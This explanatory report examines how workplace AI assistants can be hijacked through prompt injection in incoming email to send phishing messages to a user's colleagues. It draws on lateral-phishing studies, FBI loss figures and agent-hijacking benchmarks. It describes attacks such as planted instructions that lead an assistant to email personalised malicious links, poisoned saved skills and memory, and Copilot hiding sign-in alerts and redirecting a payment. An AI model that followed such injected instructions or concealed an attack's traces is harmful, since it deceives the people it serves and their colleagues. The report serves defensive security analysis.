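# Hijacked AI assistants that phish colleagues from inside an organisation

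## What does it mean for an AI assistant to phish a colleague?

A workplace AI assistant is software built on a language model that reads an employee's messages and files and can act for that employee, for instance by sending email. An outsider who gains influence over the assistant can use it to send the employee's colleagues deceptive messages from a sender they know. Before these assistants existed, criminals did this by breaking into an employee's mailbox. With an assistant, the outsider may not need the employee's password, only a way to put text where the assistant will read it.

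Suppose Alice and Bob work at the same company, Bob in the finance department, and each has an AI assistant. Alice's assistant reads her incoming email. Someone outside the company sends Alice an email containing instructions meant for her assistant, which follows them and writes to Bob. Bob sees a message from Alice or her assistant asking for something he can provide. Alice has done nothing wrong and may not know the message exists. Bob's assistant may well read it before he does.

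Saying that the assistant "phishes" Bob is slightly imprecise, because the outsider intends the deception and the assistant only carries it out. Goel (2026) makes the same distinction in the threat model of *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, which treats agents as "benign but fallible" and assumes that attackers cannot tamper with an agent's code or underlying systems but can manipulate it through what it reads. An assistant that deceived Bob for its own purposes would be a different problem with different remedies.

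### Phishing, account takeover and payment fraud

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to give up credentials (such as a password), money or access. Many definitions also assume an impostor. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has the perpetrator posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. NIST's 2019 guide *Trustworthy Email* ties phishing to "spoofed" email, which has a forged sender, but also lists the use of a legitimate account holder's own software or credentials among the phisher's tactics. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) count deceptive email from any account, forged or real. This broader definition fits Alice's case, because the message to Bob really does come from inside the company and nobody has forged anything.

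In an account takeover, someone other than the owner controls a legitimate account. Lateral phishing is phishing sent from a real, compromised account, often to people in the same organisation. Ho and colleagues traced such mail to 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. The message may carry a link to a fake login page, an infected attachment or a false payment request. Lateral phishing differs from other phishing because it exploits the trust that comes with the account. Ho and colleagues point out that the attacker benefits from this trust with both the people who receive the message and the conventional filters that screen it.

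Business email compromise, or BEC, is fraud in which a criminal uses or imitates a business email account, usually to redirect a payment. It overlaps with lateral phishing, but the two are not the same. A criminal who sends Bob a false invoice from a lookalike address commits BEC without taking over an account, while one who uses Alice's real account to collect her colleagues' passwords is phishing laterally but has not yet redirected any money. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put BEC losses at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, reported from the same figures that wire transfers made up most of those losses. Bob works in finance in our example because BEC losses are so large. The totals cover every kind of BEC and don't show how much of it, if any, involved an AI assistant.

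Prompt injection is text placed in something a model reads, such as an email, that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the user's request, the company's standing rules and the email to be summarised all reach the model as text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts to follow and which only to read. Filtering the input helps, but Goel notes that malicious input is often hard to tell from legitimate input. For example, ordinary emails also ask their readers to send files to colleagues.

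Goel also ran a small demonstration with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer models have since replaced. Without defences, the agent acted unsafely in nine of ten runs after reading software project files that contained planted instructions. Ten runs of an undefended agent, with no emails involved, are weak evidence of how often a commercial email assistant would fail. They do show that the mechanism can work without a flaw in the surrounding software.

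### What the assistant can do, and in whose name

Current AI assistants can do most of what an office worker does at a keyboard. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) describes one that can draft, send, reply to and forward email; post in channels and private chats in Teams, the company's chat service; search the organisation for documents and messages; and manage files and calendars. It is generally available for work accounts. A user can also set it to run a task on a schedule or when an email or chat message arrives. An outsider's email can therefore set Alice's assistant to work before she opens the email.

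Microsoft gives two accounts of how much user approval the assistant needs before it acts. In the overview, it says the user approves each action beforehand. In a separate Q&A about the same product, it says explicit approval is required only for "sensitive" actions. Whether an attack succeeds could depend on whether a routine-looking note from Alice to a colleague would count as sensitive.

The assistant also needs an identity, which can be one of two kinds. In the first, it acts through its user's account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a preview of the company's tools for managing agents, calls this the "on-behalf-of" arrangement. The assistant receives a token, a temporary digital pass, from the user and exchanges it for the right to act as the user. It then has the user's permissions, and its messages come from the user's account.

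An assistant can also have its own account. In Microsoft's preview, the agent has a mailbox and an address at the company's domain, and it appears in the organisational chart. Colleagues can mention it by name as they would a person. The directory marks the account as belonging to an agent. Because the account cannot have a password, it is exempt from multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that employees usually must give when they log in.

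Each arrangement fails in its own way. An assistant that works through Alice's account can reach whatever Alice can reach, but Microsoft characterises that access as short-lived, granted at the time of the request. The access of an agent with its own account persists and accumulates. Such an agent starts with nothing except what people share with it, yet any user can share something, for instance by forwarding an email, and the agent may draw on that material later when it answers somebody else. (Microsoft lists a third pattern, in which the agent acts as an application with fixed permissions. It matters less here because a colleague is unlikely to take an application for a correspondent.)

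Bob can see the difference in the sender line, which shows either Alice's name or the name of an agent he knows to be hers. He can tell from the agent's name that software wrote the message, but not whose wishes the software was carrying out. Some products blur the distinction. Microsoft's June announcement of Scout, an always-on assistant, described a class of agents that have their own identity and also act on the user's behalf (Microsoft, 2026).

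### Three kinds of compromise

Bob could receive the same message, word for word, after three quite different events.

In one case, a criminal has taken over Alice's account and uses her assistant, which works as designed and follows instructions from whoever is logged in. Goel describes a version in which an attacker with a stolen user account directs a company-wide agent to fetch sensitive material. The damage can exceed what the account alone would allow, because the agent runs on the company's broad credentials rather than the user's narrower ones. Limiting the agent to the user's own permissions removes that extra access, but the criminal can still reach everything Alice can. This is an account takeover that the assistant makes faster, and the usual first response of locking the criminal out of the account is the right one.

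In another case, the assistant has read a prompt injection and is following it with Alice's access and identity, though nobody has stolen anything. This is the plain sense of a hijacked assistant, and it is what happens in the example. The outsider never logs in, so the security team has no strange login to find. Changing Alice's password achieves nothing, because the outsider didn't use it to get in. The outsider also has less control than a criminal at the keyboard, because the model may or may not follow the injected text.

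The remaining possibility is that someone, or an earlier injection, has altered the configuration, saved instructions or memory that the assistant keeps between tasks. These products commonly store instructions. Cowork, for example, automatically finds a user's custom "skills", which are saved instructions for particular kinds of task, at the start of every session. Goel lists lasting changes as a separate risk because a malicious change persists after the run in which it was made and affects later ones. Goel's examples come from software deployment, so they support the general point about lasting changes more than its application to email. If Alice's assistant were altered this way, deleting the outsider's email would no longer help. The assistant could keep misbehaving for days after the email was gone, and each new message would have no visible connection with it.

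These cases can overlap. A hijacked assistant may write something false into its own memory, or its message may persuade Bob to hand over a password, which gives a criminal control of Bob's account as in an ordinary account takeover. Distinguishing the cases is still useful, partly because the evidence is so uneven. The emails that Ho and colleagues studied date from 2018, before offices had assistants of this kind, and came from accounts that attackers had taken over. The findings are direct evidence of how recipients treat mail from a familiar account, but offer only an analogy for what a hijacked assistant would send, or how often.

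### What email authentication checks

Email originally let a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now limit this, and companies rely on them heavily against phishing. The message to Bob gets past all three because of what each one compares.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the machine that delivers a message. The owner of a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on that list. The domain comes from the "envelope" address, which servers use during delivery and the reader normally doesn't see.

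With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a private key to digitally sign the message body and selected headers. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from the domain's public records. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the signed parts on the way, and it ties the message to the domain that published the key.

Neither check covers the address that the reader sees. A fraudster can set up a domain, publish correct records for it, pass SPF, and still put Alice's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) does check that address. A message passes DMARC only if it has passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. In the usual "relaxed" setting, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation; in the "strict" setting, they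 must be identical. The domain's owner can also publish a preference for whether receivers should take no particular action on messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

If the company has set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, the message from Alice's assistant passes all three. It passes SPF because it leaves through the company's own mail system, which is on the company's list. It passes DKIM because the company's server signs it, and DMARC because the "From" address carries the company's domain, which matches. A message from an agent with its own mailbox at the same domain would also pass, as would one from a criminal logged in as Alice. None of the checks covers who wrote the message or why.

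Herr and Levine (2026) explain in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, that DMARC validates only the use of the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, which distinguishes Alice from everyone else at the company. They add that a pass does not guarantee that the message is safe to deliver. NIST states that such techniques will not prevent malicious email from compromised legitimate accounts. Ho and colleagues made use of this limitation when they sorted phishing emails by hand, accepting a pass on SPF or DKIM as evidence that a message had come from a hijacked employee account and not from an outside forger.

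Mail between two colleagues may not go through the three checks at all. Microsoft says it applies them to inbound mail, and a customer wrote on Microsoft Tech Community, the company's discussion site, that normal internal messages skip them. One customer's comment is weak evidence, and practice probably varies with how a company routes its mail. Whether or not the checks run, Bob gets no warning. He may even be falsely reassured, since some mail programs display an icon or a colour for messages that pass, and NIST cautions that passing does not make the contents authentic.

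The S/MIME and OpenPGP standards attach a signature that belongs to a person rather than a domain, and NIST points to them for the assurance that SPF, DKIM and DMARC lack. An AI assistant weakens that assurance, because software that can send mail as Alice may also be able to sign as Alice. This is one reason for the interest in giving agents their own signed identities.

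## What do hijacked employee accounts show about internal phishing?

Ho and colleagues, from several universities and the email security company Barracuda Networks, carried out the first large study of lateral phishing. They searched 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018, and found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. The attackers wrote to 101,276 different recipients, 41,740 of whom worked at the same organisation as the account's owner. They had to choose recipients and write messages without an AI assistant, so their habits give a baseline for judging what might change when software can do that work.

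Lateral phishing affected 33 of the 92 organisations, but that share overstates how common it was, because the team picked 23 of the 92 for having already reported it. The other 69 were a random sample, and ten of those, about 14%, had at least one incident in the seven months. Because ten is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8% to 25%. All 92 were also English-language customers of one security company, so they may not resemble employers in general. Lateral phishing tended to recur within affected organisations, and 20 of the 33 had phishing from two or more hijacked accounts.

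Users and administrators had reported 1,694 of the emails, and the team's detector found the rest. Both sources were more likely to catch mass mailings, because a message sent to 500 people is more likely to reach someone who reports it, and the detector used the number of recipients as a signal. Both could easily have missed a single careful note from Alice's account to Bob. This bias affects most of the findings below.

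### How many of the attacks worked

Ho and colleagues could see the emails but had no record of who typed a password into a fake login page, so they inferred success from what the recipient's account did next. If Alice's hijacked account phishes Bob, and Bob's account then starts phishing other people in much the same way, the first message probably fooled him.

The team counted a success only when four conditions held. First, Bob had received the phishing email from Alice's account. Second, his account later sent phishing emails of its own. Third, the two attacks had the same subject line or linked to the same web domain, or Bob had sent a reply suggesting that he had been fooled. Fourth, Bob's account began phishing within two days, or the two messages or their links were nearly identical. The two-day limit came from earlier research, in which roughly three quarters of the people who clicked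 on spam did so within that time. The alternative allowed for people who read the email late, and the longest gap counted under it was 17 days.

By this test, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the hijacking of at least 23 more. That is about 0.15 new accounts for each original one, too few for an attack to sustain itself.

The method can miss many successful attacks because it counts one only if the attacker goes on to phish from the new account. A criminal who obtained Bob's password and quietly read his mail, or used his account to redirect a payment, would not be counted, though these may well be the more profitable choices if Bob works in finance. The team also could not see what happened to recipients at other organisations, who made up more than half the total. The method could also overcount, because the same criminal might have obtained Alice's and Bob's passwords separately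 and used them one after the other. The conditions make this less likely but do not rule it out. Ho and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative, and given how much the method leaves out, 11% is best read as a minimum.

They also estimated a conversion rate, the number of newly compromised accounts divided by the number of recipients contacted. The median was one new account for every 542 fellow employees, and the most efficient attacker needed 26. The median must describe the 17 attackers with a detected success, since the rate for the other 137 was zero. Across all the attackers, the rate was about one new account for every 1,800 colleagues contacted. These rates are probably too low for the same reasons as the 11%. Still, they suggest that any one recipient was unlikely to be caught, even by an email from a real colleague's address, which would explain why 94% of the attackers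 wrote to more than 100 people.

### Whom they wrote to, what they wrote and when

Ho and colleagues sorted the hijacked accounts by their recipients. An account's "recent contacts" are everyone it had emailed in the 30 days before the attack.

| Recipient strategy | Accounts | Who received the phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Account-agnostic | 63 | Mostly outsiders with no close tie to the account |
| Targeted-recipient | 44 | At least a third of the account's recent contacts |
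| Organisation-wide | 39 | Large numbers of colleagues, few of them recent contacts |
| Lateral-organisation | 2 | People at other organisations in the same industry |
| Inconclusive | 6 | No clear pattern |

The team inferred the attackers' strategies from the recipient lists and could not see whether an attacker had opened the address book. It also set some of the cut-offs after looking at the data, so they are somewhat arbitrary. Even so, the largest group made little use of the personal connections that make Alice's account valuable. The organisation-wide attackers used her employer's name and mostly ignored her acquaintances. Only the 44 targeted-recipient attackers, 29% of the total, seem to have targeted people who had reason to expect an email from her.

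The messages were even less personal. The team grouped the emails into 180 incidents, each made up of the emails that one account sent under one subject line. In 113 of them the topic would have suited anybody with an email address, and in another 54 it would have suited almost any workplace. Only 13, or 7%, relied on specific details about the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. The two main stories were that someone had shared a document and that something was wrong with the recipient's account. All the phishing messages together used only 444 different common English words, while a random sample of 1,000 emails from the same dataset used 2,516.

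The timing looked more convincing. All but three incidents took place on a weekday, two thirds of them between Monday and Wednesday. In 147 of the 180 incidents, the attacker sent email during hours when the account's owner had been sending it in the previous month. Of the other 33, 18 fell outside those hours and 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing that month. Ho and colleagues suggest that the attackers either lived in similar time zones or deliberately kept to the owner's hours. Either way, Bob could not have relied on an odd sending time to spot the phishing email.

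In 48 of the 154 hijacked accounts (31%), the attacker reassured recipients, quickly deleted messages, or both. Recipients replied to 107 of the accounts, often to ask whether the message was genuine, and 27 of those attackers wrote back to reassure them. Thirty attackers deleted phishing emails or the replies to them within 30 seconds, which made it harder for the account's owner to notice.

### Which habits came from the cost of effort

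Oddly, criminals with full access to Alice's mailbox mostly sent messages that a stranger could have written. Ho and colleagues offer two possible explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Generic messages may have worked well enough that tailoring them was not worth the time. Alternatively, criminals who used to write from outside addresses may have switched to hijacked accounts as outside phishing became harder, and kept their old methods.

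The replies fit the first explanation quite well. Answering Bob's question takes a minute, and Bob is already engaged. Reading Alice's correspondence to find out what she and Bob are working on takes longer, and the attacker would have to do it again for each of several hundred recipients, nearly all of whom would ignore the resulting email. If this explanation is right, the attackers focused their effort where it was most likely to succeed, though three quarters of the attackers who received replies didn't answer them.

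Several of the attackers' habits from 2018 therefore look like ways of saving labour. The clearest is using generic topics, followed by leaving out names, choosing recipients loosely and not answering questions. An assistant with access to the mailbox could reduce the work involved in all of these. It could find the last exchange between Alice and Bob, match its subject and tone, and do the same for the next colleague with little extra effort. It could also answer doubters, if it was still following the attacker's instructions when their replies arrived.

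Criminals with stolen access have already begun to automate some of this work. *ARToken*, a 2026 investigation by Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, describes a criminal service that uses language models to produce three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox its customers break into. Because these are account takeovers with AI help, the case provides little evidence of how well a hijacked assistant would perform, but it suggests that the labour shortage behind those generic emails is easing.

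Other habits had little to do with labour. In 2018, sending one email to hundreds of people already took almost no effort, and many attackers hid the recipients from one another so that nobody could warn the rest. Writing at a plausible hour was also easy, so an assistant adds little to either. Nor does an assistant remove the problem that tailored messages have to be sent separately to each recipient. Ho and colleagues saw one attacker set off a protective mechanism by trying to send hundreds of individual emails.

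The 2018 data can't show whether tailored messages would catch more people, because thirteen targeted incidents are too few and the study gives no success rate by type of content. The 7% figure is also probably too low, because neither users nor the detector was likely to find tailored messages sent to a few people.

### One campaign in January 2026

In January 2026 Microsoft described a campaign against several energy companies that combined many of the more laborious methods. It began with an email from an account, probably already compromised, at an organisation the recipients trusted. The link in the email led to an "adversary-in-the-middle" attack, in which the attacker intercepts traffic between the user and the real login service and steals the session cookie, the small file that keeps the user logged in. With the cookie, the attacker can get into the account despite multi-factor authentication.

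Once inside, the attacker set up a mailbox rule that deleted incoming email and marked it as read. The attacker then sent more than 600 phishing emails to the user's contacts inside and outside the company and to distribution lists, choosing recipients from recent threads in the inbox. When some recipients questioned whether the email was genuine, the attacker read their messages and replied. Microsoft says the attacker may have done this to assure them that it was. The attacker then deleted the exchanges, along with bounced messages and out-of-office notices. Colleagues who clicked on the link were targeted with another attack of the same kind, and Microsoft found further compromised users by matching the IP addresses from which the attackers logged in.

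None of these methods was new. Ho and colleagues would class this as a targeted-recipient attacker. The attacker also answered doubters and removed traces of the attack, and only nine of the 154 accounts in 2018 did both. Microsoft calls such methods common in BEC, but one campaign that a company chose to publicise cannot show how common they are. In a campaign like this, Bob would have received a message from someone he had recently corresponded with, and an answer from the same address if he wrote back to check.

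Microsoft does not attribute any of this to an AI assistant. But the attackers read recent threads, chose recipients from them, sent email and answered replies, and a hijacked assistant could do all of this without a stolen login session.

### How common lateral phishing is now

Recent figures range from about 2% to about a third, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest figure comes from counting messages. Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) draws on a random sample of nearly 800,000 malicious emails that the email security company detected among its customers between July and December 2025. Compromised accounts inside the recipient's organisation sent 2.3% of the phishing and 13% of the business email compromise (BEC). Abnormal AI defines BEC more broadly than the FBI does. Its definition covers nearly any deception by a supposedly trusted sender other than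 phishing for credentials, including gift card and fake job scams.

Education pulls these averages up. In that sector, 7.1% of phishing came from inside the institution, more than seven times the share in the next-highest industry. For students, the share was nearly one in eight. Abnormal AI points to reused passwords, forgotten accounts that still work, and thousands of new users every term. Hijacked student accounts are used mainly against other students, which is quite different from an attack within Alice and Bob's finance department.

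The share of BEC sent from internal accounts also rises with an organisation's size, from 0.24% at organisations with up to 1,000 mailboxes to 23.2% at those with more than 50,000. Abnormal AI explains that a large organisation has more accounts to break into and more colleagues to reach from each one, whereas employees at a small company can walk over to a colleague's desk and ask about a message. That is plausible, but counting messages probably exaggerates the pattern, since one hijacked account at a huge organisation can send thousands of them. Large universities may also account for some of the pattern. Ho and colleagues found lateral phishing even at organisations with fewer than 100 employees.

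Figures based on break-ins are much higher. Cisco Talos also investigates attacks for organisations that call it in. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* reports that attackers used compromised internal accounts for further phishing in a third of all its cases that quarter, up from a quarter of cases in the previous three months. For 2025 as a whole, Cisco's *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* gives a figure of more than a third, but only of phishing incidents. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* reports that, by that quarter, internal phishing was the method Talos saw most often for moving from one compromised account or machine to the next.

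The two kinds of figure are compatible, because lateral phishing can be a small share of all phishing and still be a frequent next step once a criminal has an account. Abnormal AI counts attack messages of every kind, including huge numbers from outsiders who never get in. Talos sees organisations where an attacker has usually got in already and done enough damage for someone to call for help. Its figures are therefore closer to the situation after an assistant has been hijacked, though they don't measure how often that hijacking happens. Neither source gives a reliable trend since 2018, because nobody has repeated the earlier study with the same method.

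In one 2025 case, an attacker sent almost 3,000 emails from a single account to people inside and outside the organisation. Almost 30 went to employees, at least three of whom clicked on the link. That is around one in ten, far above the conversion rates from 2018, but this is a single case and a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password. In another case, from spring 2026, attackers sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam emails from one mailbox shortly after getting into it.

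A campaign that Talos followed from April to June 2026, mainly against Australian organisations, comes closer to what a hijacked assistant might do. The attackers used each new mailbox's contact list to find the next victims, and attached documents that software had generated and tailored to the recipient. Talos does not say whether a language model was involved, but tailoring at that scale was almost entirely absent from the attacks that Ho and colleagues studied.

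Most of the content of internal phishing messages may still be fairly generic. Cisco Talos reports in *Phishing and MFA exploitation* that phishing in 2025 moved towards everyday business tasks such as travel, expenses and IT requests. Those topics would suit almost any employer, so attackers seem to have moved from writing for anybody to writing for any office worker, still without needing personal details. The finding covers phishing in general, and much more of that comes from outside an organisation than from inside.

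Attackers also seem more willing to use accounts at one organisation to phish similar organisations, which they did with only two accounts in the 2018 data. Microsoft reported in October 2025 that criminals had used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to phish nearly 6,000 accounts at 25 universities. They wanted to get into staff payroll records and divert salaries to their own bank accounts. Attackers can evidently exploit a shared profession or sector in place of a shared employer, and an employee's assistant may well hold correspondence with both colleagues and peers elsewhere.

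### What the losses include

The $3.05 billion in BEC losses for 2025 came from 24,768 complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $123,000 per complaint and 15% of all losses reported to IC3 that year. There were nearly eight times as many phishing and spoofing complaints, but their losses totalled only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. The gap is partly due to how losses are classified, because a stolen password causes no loss until somebody uses it, and if it later leads to a diverted payment, the loss may well be recorded under BEC.

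The report's crime tables list business email compromise (BEC) as a single category, with no separate figure for messages sent from a colleague's real account. The FBI also labels some complaints "AI related". These accounted for $893 million of losses in 2025, but the label applies across all types of crime, so the figure doesn't measure losses from hijacked assistants.

Losses from internal accounts can't be reliably estimated by applying Abnormal AI's 13% to the FBI's $3 billion total, which would give roughly $400 million a year. The 13% is a share of messages that one company detected, including scams against students for small amounts, while the $3 billion comes from frauds that succeeded and that victims reported. The true figure could be a good deal higher if requests from colleagues' real accounts succeed more often than those from outside impostors, or far lower if most internal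 BEC consists of gift card scams on campus.

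## How often can an assistant be made to send messages its user did not ask for?

Most of the evidence about assistants comes from tests, because the FBI's loss figures and the studies of hijacked accounts don't show whether software wrote or sent a message. How often an attack works depends heavily on how the attacker got in. A criminal who is logged in as an employee hardly needs to trick her assistant, but an outsider who can only email her has to get the assistant to follow instructions in the email. In tests since January 2025, the success rate for attacks by email has ranged from zero to 81%.

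### Using the assistant from a stolen account

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated five ways to misuse Microsoft's Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, reported that several of them needed an email account that the attacker had already broken into. Copilot could then imitate the owner's writing style, help the attacker send colleagues large numbers of convincing emails with malicious links or attachments, and quickly find sensitive material in documents and correspondence.

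These were proofs of concept, and Lazzaro noted that they did not show that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury to fix the weaknesses. The demonstration is now mostly of historical interest because the products and their models have changed so much in the two years since.

In Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), the security company's testers started with a stolen employee account and used Copilot at nearly every stage of the attack. Copilot set up a mailbox rule that hid sign-in alerts, helped the testers identify the company's executives, and drafted an email to the CEO in the employee's style, based on a conversation the two were already having. The CEO clicked the link, which let the testers capture the CEO's login session. Copilot then searched the CEO's mailbox for pending payments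 and found a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. The testers had it draft a note asking the finance team to change the bank details, and the finance team sent the money to the attackers' account.

Barracuda sells email security and says its products would have caught the attack. It describes a single run and calls it a simulation, so we can learn little from the responses of the CEO and the finance team about how real people would behave. The testers chose each step and typed each request themselves. The test does show that Copilot would do all of these tasks for somebody logged in as the employee.

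A success rate would mean little here, since drafting emails in the owner's style is part of what Copilot is for. More useful measures would be how much time the assistant saves an attacker, or how many more colleagues the resulting emails fool, but Barracuda measured neither. It concludes that the assistant gives attackers no new privileges and that the attack is "not fundamentally new", but that its speed and scale change. That seems right, although the size of the change is a guess without a comparison against an attacker working by hand.

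### Getting the assistant to follow an email

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early and unusually relevant set of tests. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes attempts to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that was among the best of its time at resisting such attacks.

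CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test suite from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking. In each trial, the agent works on a legitimate task from its user and comes across data, such as an email or a file, in which the testers have planted an attack. They count the agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

The existing suite had no phishing task, so CAISI added one. The planted instructions were to find everyone the agent's user was meeting that day and send each of them a personalised email with a link an attacker could control. This closely resembles the example of Alice and Bob, because the recipients know the user and expect to hear from them.

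In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, even though nobody had designed them for those, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the office where Alice's assistant works.

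Neither figure is specific to phishing. CAISI also averaged the results for five attacker tasks, including phishing, and got a success rate of 57% for a single attempt. The other tasks ranged from emailing a stranger something harmless to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Success varied a lot between tasks, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. However, CAISI says it could frequently get the agent to follow the attacker's instructions in each of the three areas it had added, which were phishing, running malicious programs and mass data theft.

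Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so its 81% rate is weak evidence about current models. The rise from 11% to 81% matters more, because the model stayed the same and only the effort put into the attacks changed. A low rate against known attacks may just mean that nobody has tried hard enough yet.

### How much the choice of model matters

CAISI later compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In the simulated tests, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails.

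Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that a DeepSeek model produced phishing emails in 48% of the hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none. This figure is second-hand, and it is unclear which DeepSeek model it applies to. The outlet names V3.1, but NIST bases its own comparison on R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model.

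A gap of this size is at least consistent with other results from the evaluation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, and that the gaps for phishing were comparable. On these tests, a company's choice of model for its assistants could have changed its risk roughly tenfold.

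### Attempts and delivered messages

Ticong's figure is for codes that the model *tried* to leak. A test that counts attempts will give a higher figure than one that counts actual leaks if other software blocks some attempts.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, explicitly count attempted actions. They ran 19 current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in a simulated company with ten business systems such as Slack and Salesforce. A gateway between the agent and these systems let the agent read everything, blocked every change, including every outgoing message, and recorded what it tried to do. If an agent wrote a customer a reply containing a confidential score, the run counted as a disclosure even though the customer never received the reply.

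Counting this way makes sense for comparing models, because otherwise a model that is easily hijacked would look safe behind a strict gateway. But a 48% rate in such a test doesn't mean that 48% of attacks would put a phishing email in Bob's inbox, because Alice might have to approve the message first, or the company's mail system might refuse to send it.

The models in this benchmark followed material planted in company records in 266 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, or about 12%. Every model, including the newest, did so at least once. The 12% includes cases where the planted items were false records rather than commands, so it is not a hijacking rate. In one task, for instance, Slack messages falsely said that a customer's support ticket had been reopened, and 16 of the 19 models passed this on as fact. Some tasks had no planted material, so the rate among runs with planted material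 must be higher than 12%. None of the tasks was designed to measure phishing.

### Where the rates stand in 2026

The best models now resist known attacks very well. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a private benchmark that hides attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks ever hijacked it. This is striking for an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), because DeepSeek's open-weight models had done so poorly less than a year earlier.

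CAISI also used an automated system that kept producing new attacks and testing them on each model. This narrower test used one attacker task and one way of delivering the attack. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

Anthropic also reports low rates for its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document published with the model in July, includes results on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder reports the share of cases in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts:

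| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages for its user, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. In CAISI's tests in early 2025, the attack success rate reached 80% after 25 attempts. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference this large almost certainly reflects real progress.

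Zero out of 129 doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate of about 2% would still occasionally produce that result. Findings from a browser agent also may not carry over to an email assistant, and neither result measures how often Opus 5 would send phishing emails.

The table covers one developer's models. In a comparison of three developers' disclosures that predates these models, VentureBeat found that only one had published how the success rate of attacks rose as the number of attempts increased from one to 200. Without such figures, a buyer can't easily tell whether a competing assistant is more or less vulnerable.

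Buyers can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to hijack. Anthropic says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 did better on the Gray Swan benchmark. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a similar pattern in a public contest run by Gray Swan, where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

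### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If we assume for simplicity that the 15 attempts behind the 2.0% for Opus 5 were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 0.13% of the time, or roughly once in 740 attempts. An outsider who emailed 1,000 employees who use such assistants would expect to hijack one or two, with about a 74% chance of hijacking at least one. Those odds would not deter many criminals. In 2018 the typical successful attacker gained one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, and email costs no more to send now than it did then.

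Real attempts are not independent, though, as CAISI's early tests show. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each try, practically all of them would have worked within 25 tries. On average only 80% did, so some attacks must have failed on every try. The same would probably be true inside a company where everyone uses the same assistant. An injection that fails against Alice's assistant will probably fail against most of the others, while one that works may well work against many. The average number of hijacked assistants could be the same as in the simple calculation, but most campaigns would hijack none and a few would hijack many.

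The success rate per attempt may not be the most important number, because an attacker needs to find only one injection that works and can then reuse it. In the red-teaming competition, CAISI found families of attacks that often carried over between models and tasks. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten the weaker models were not especially likely to work on the more robust ones. An attack developed against a strong model can therefore also work against other companies' assistants.

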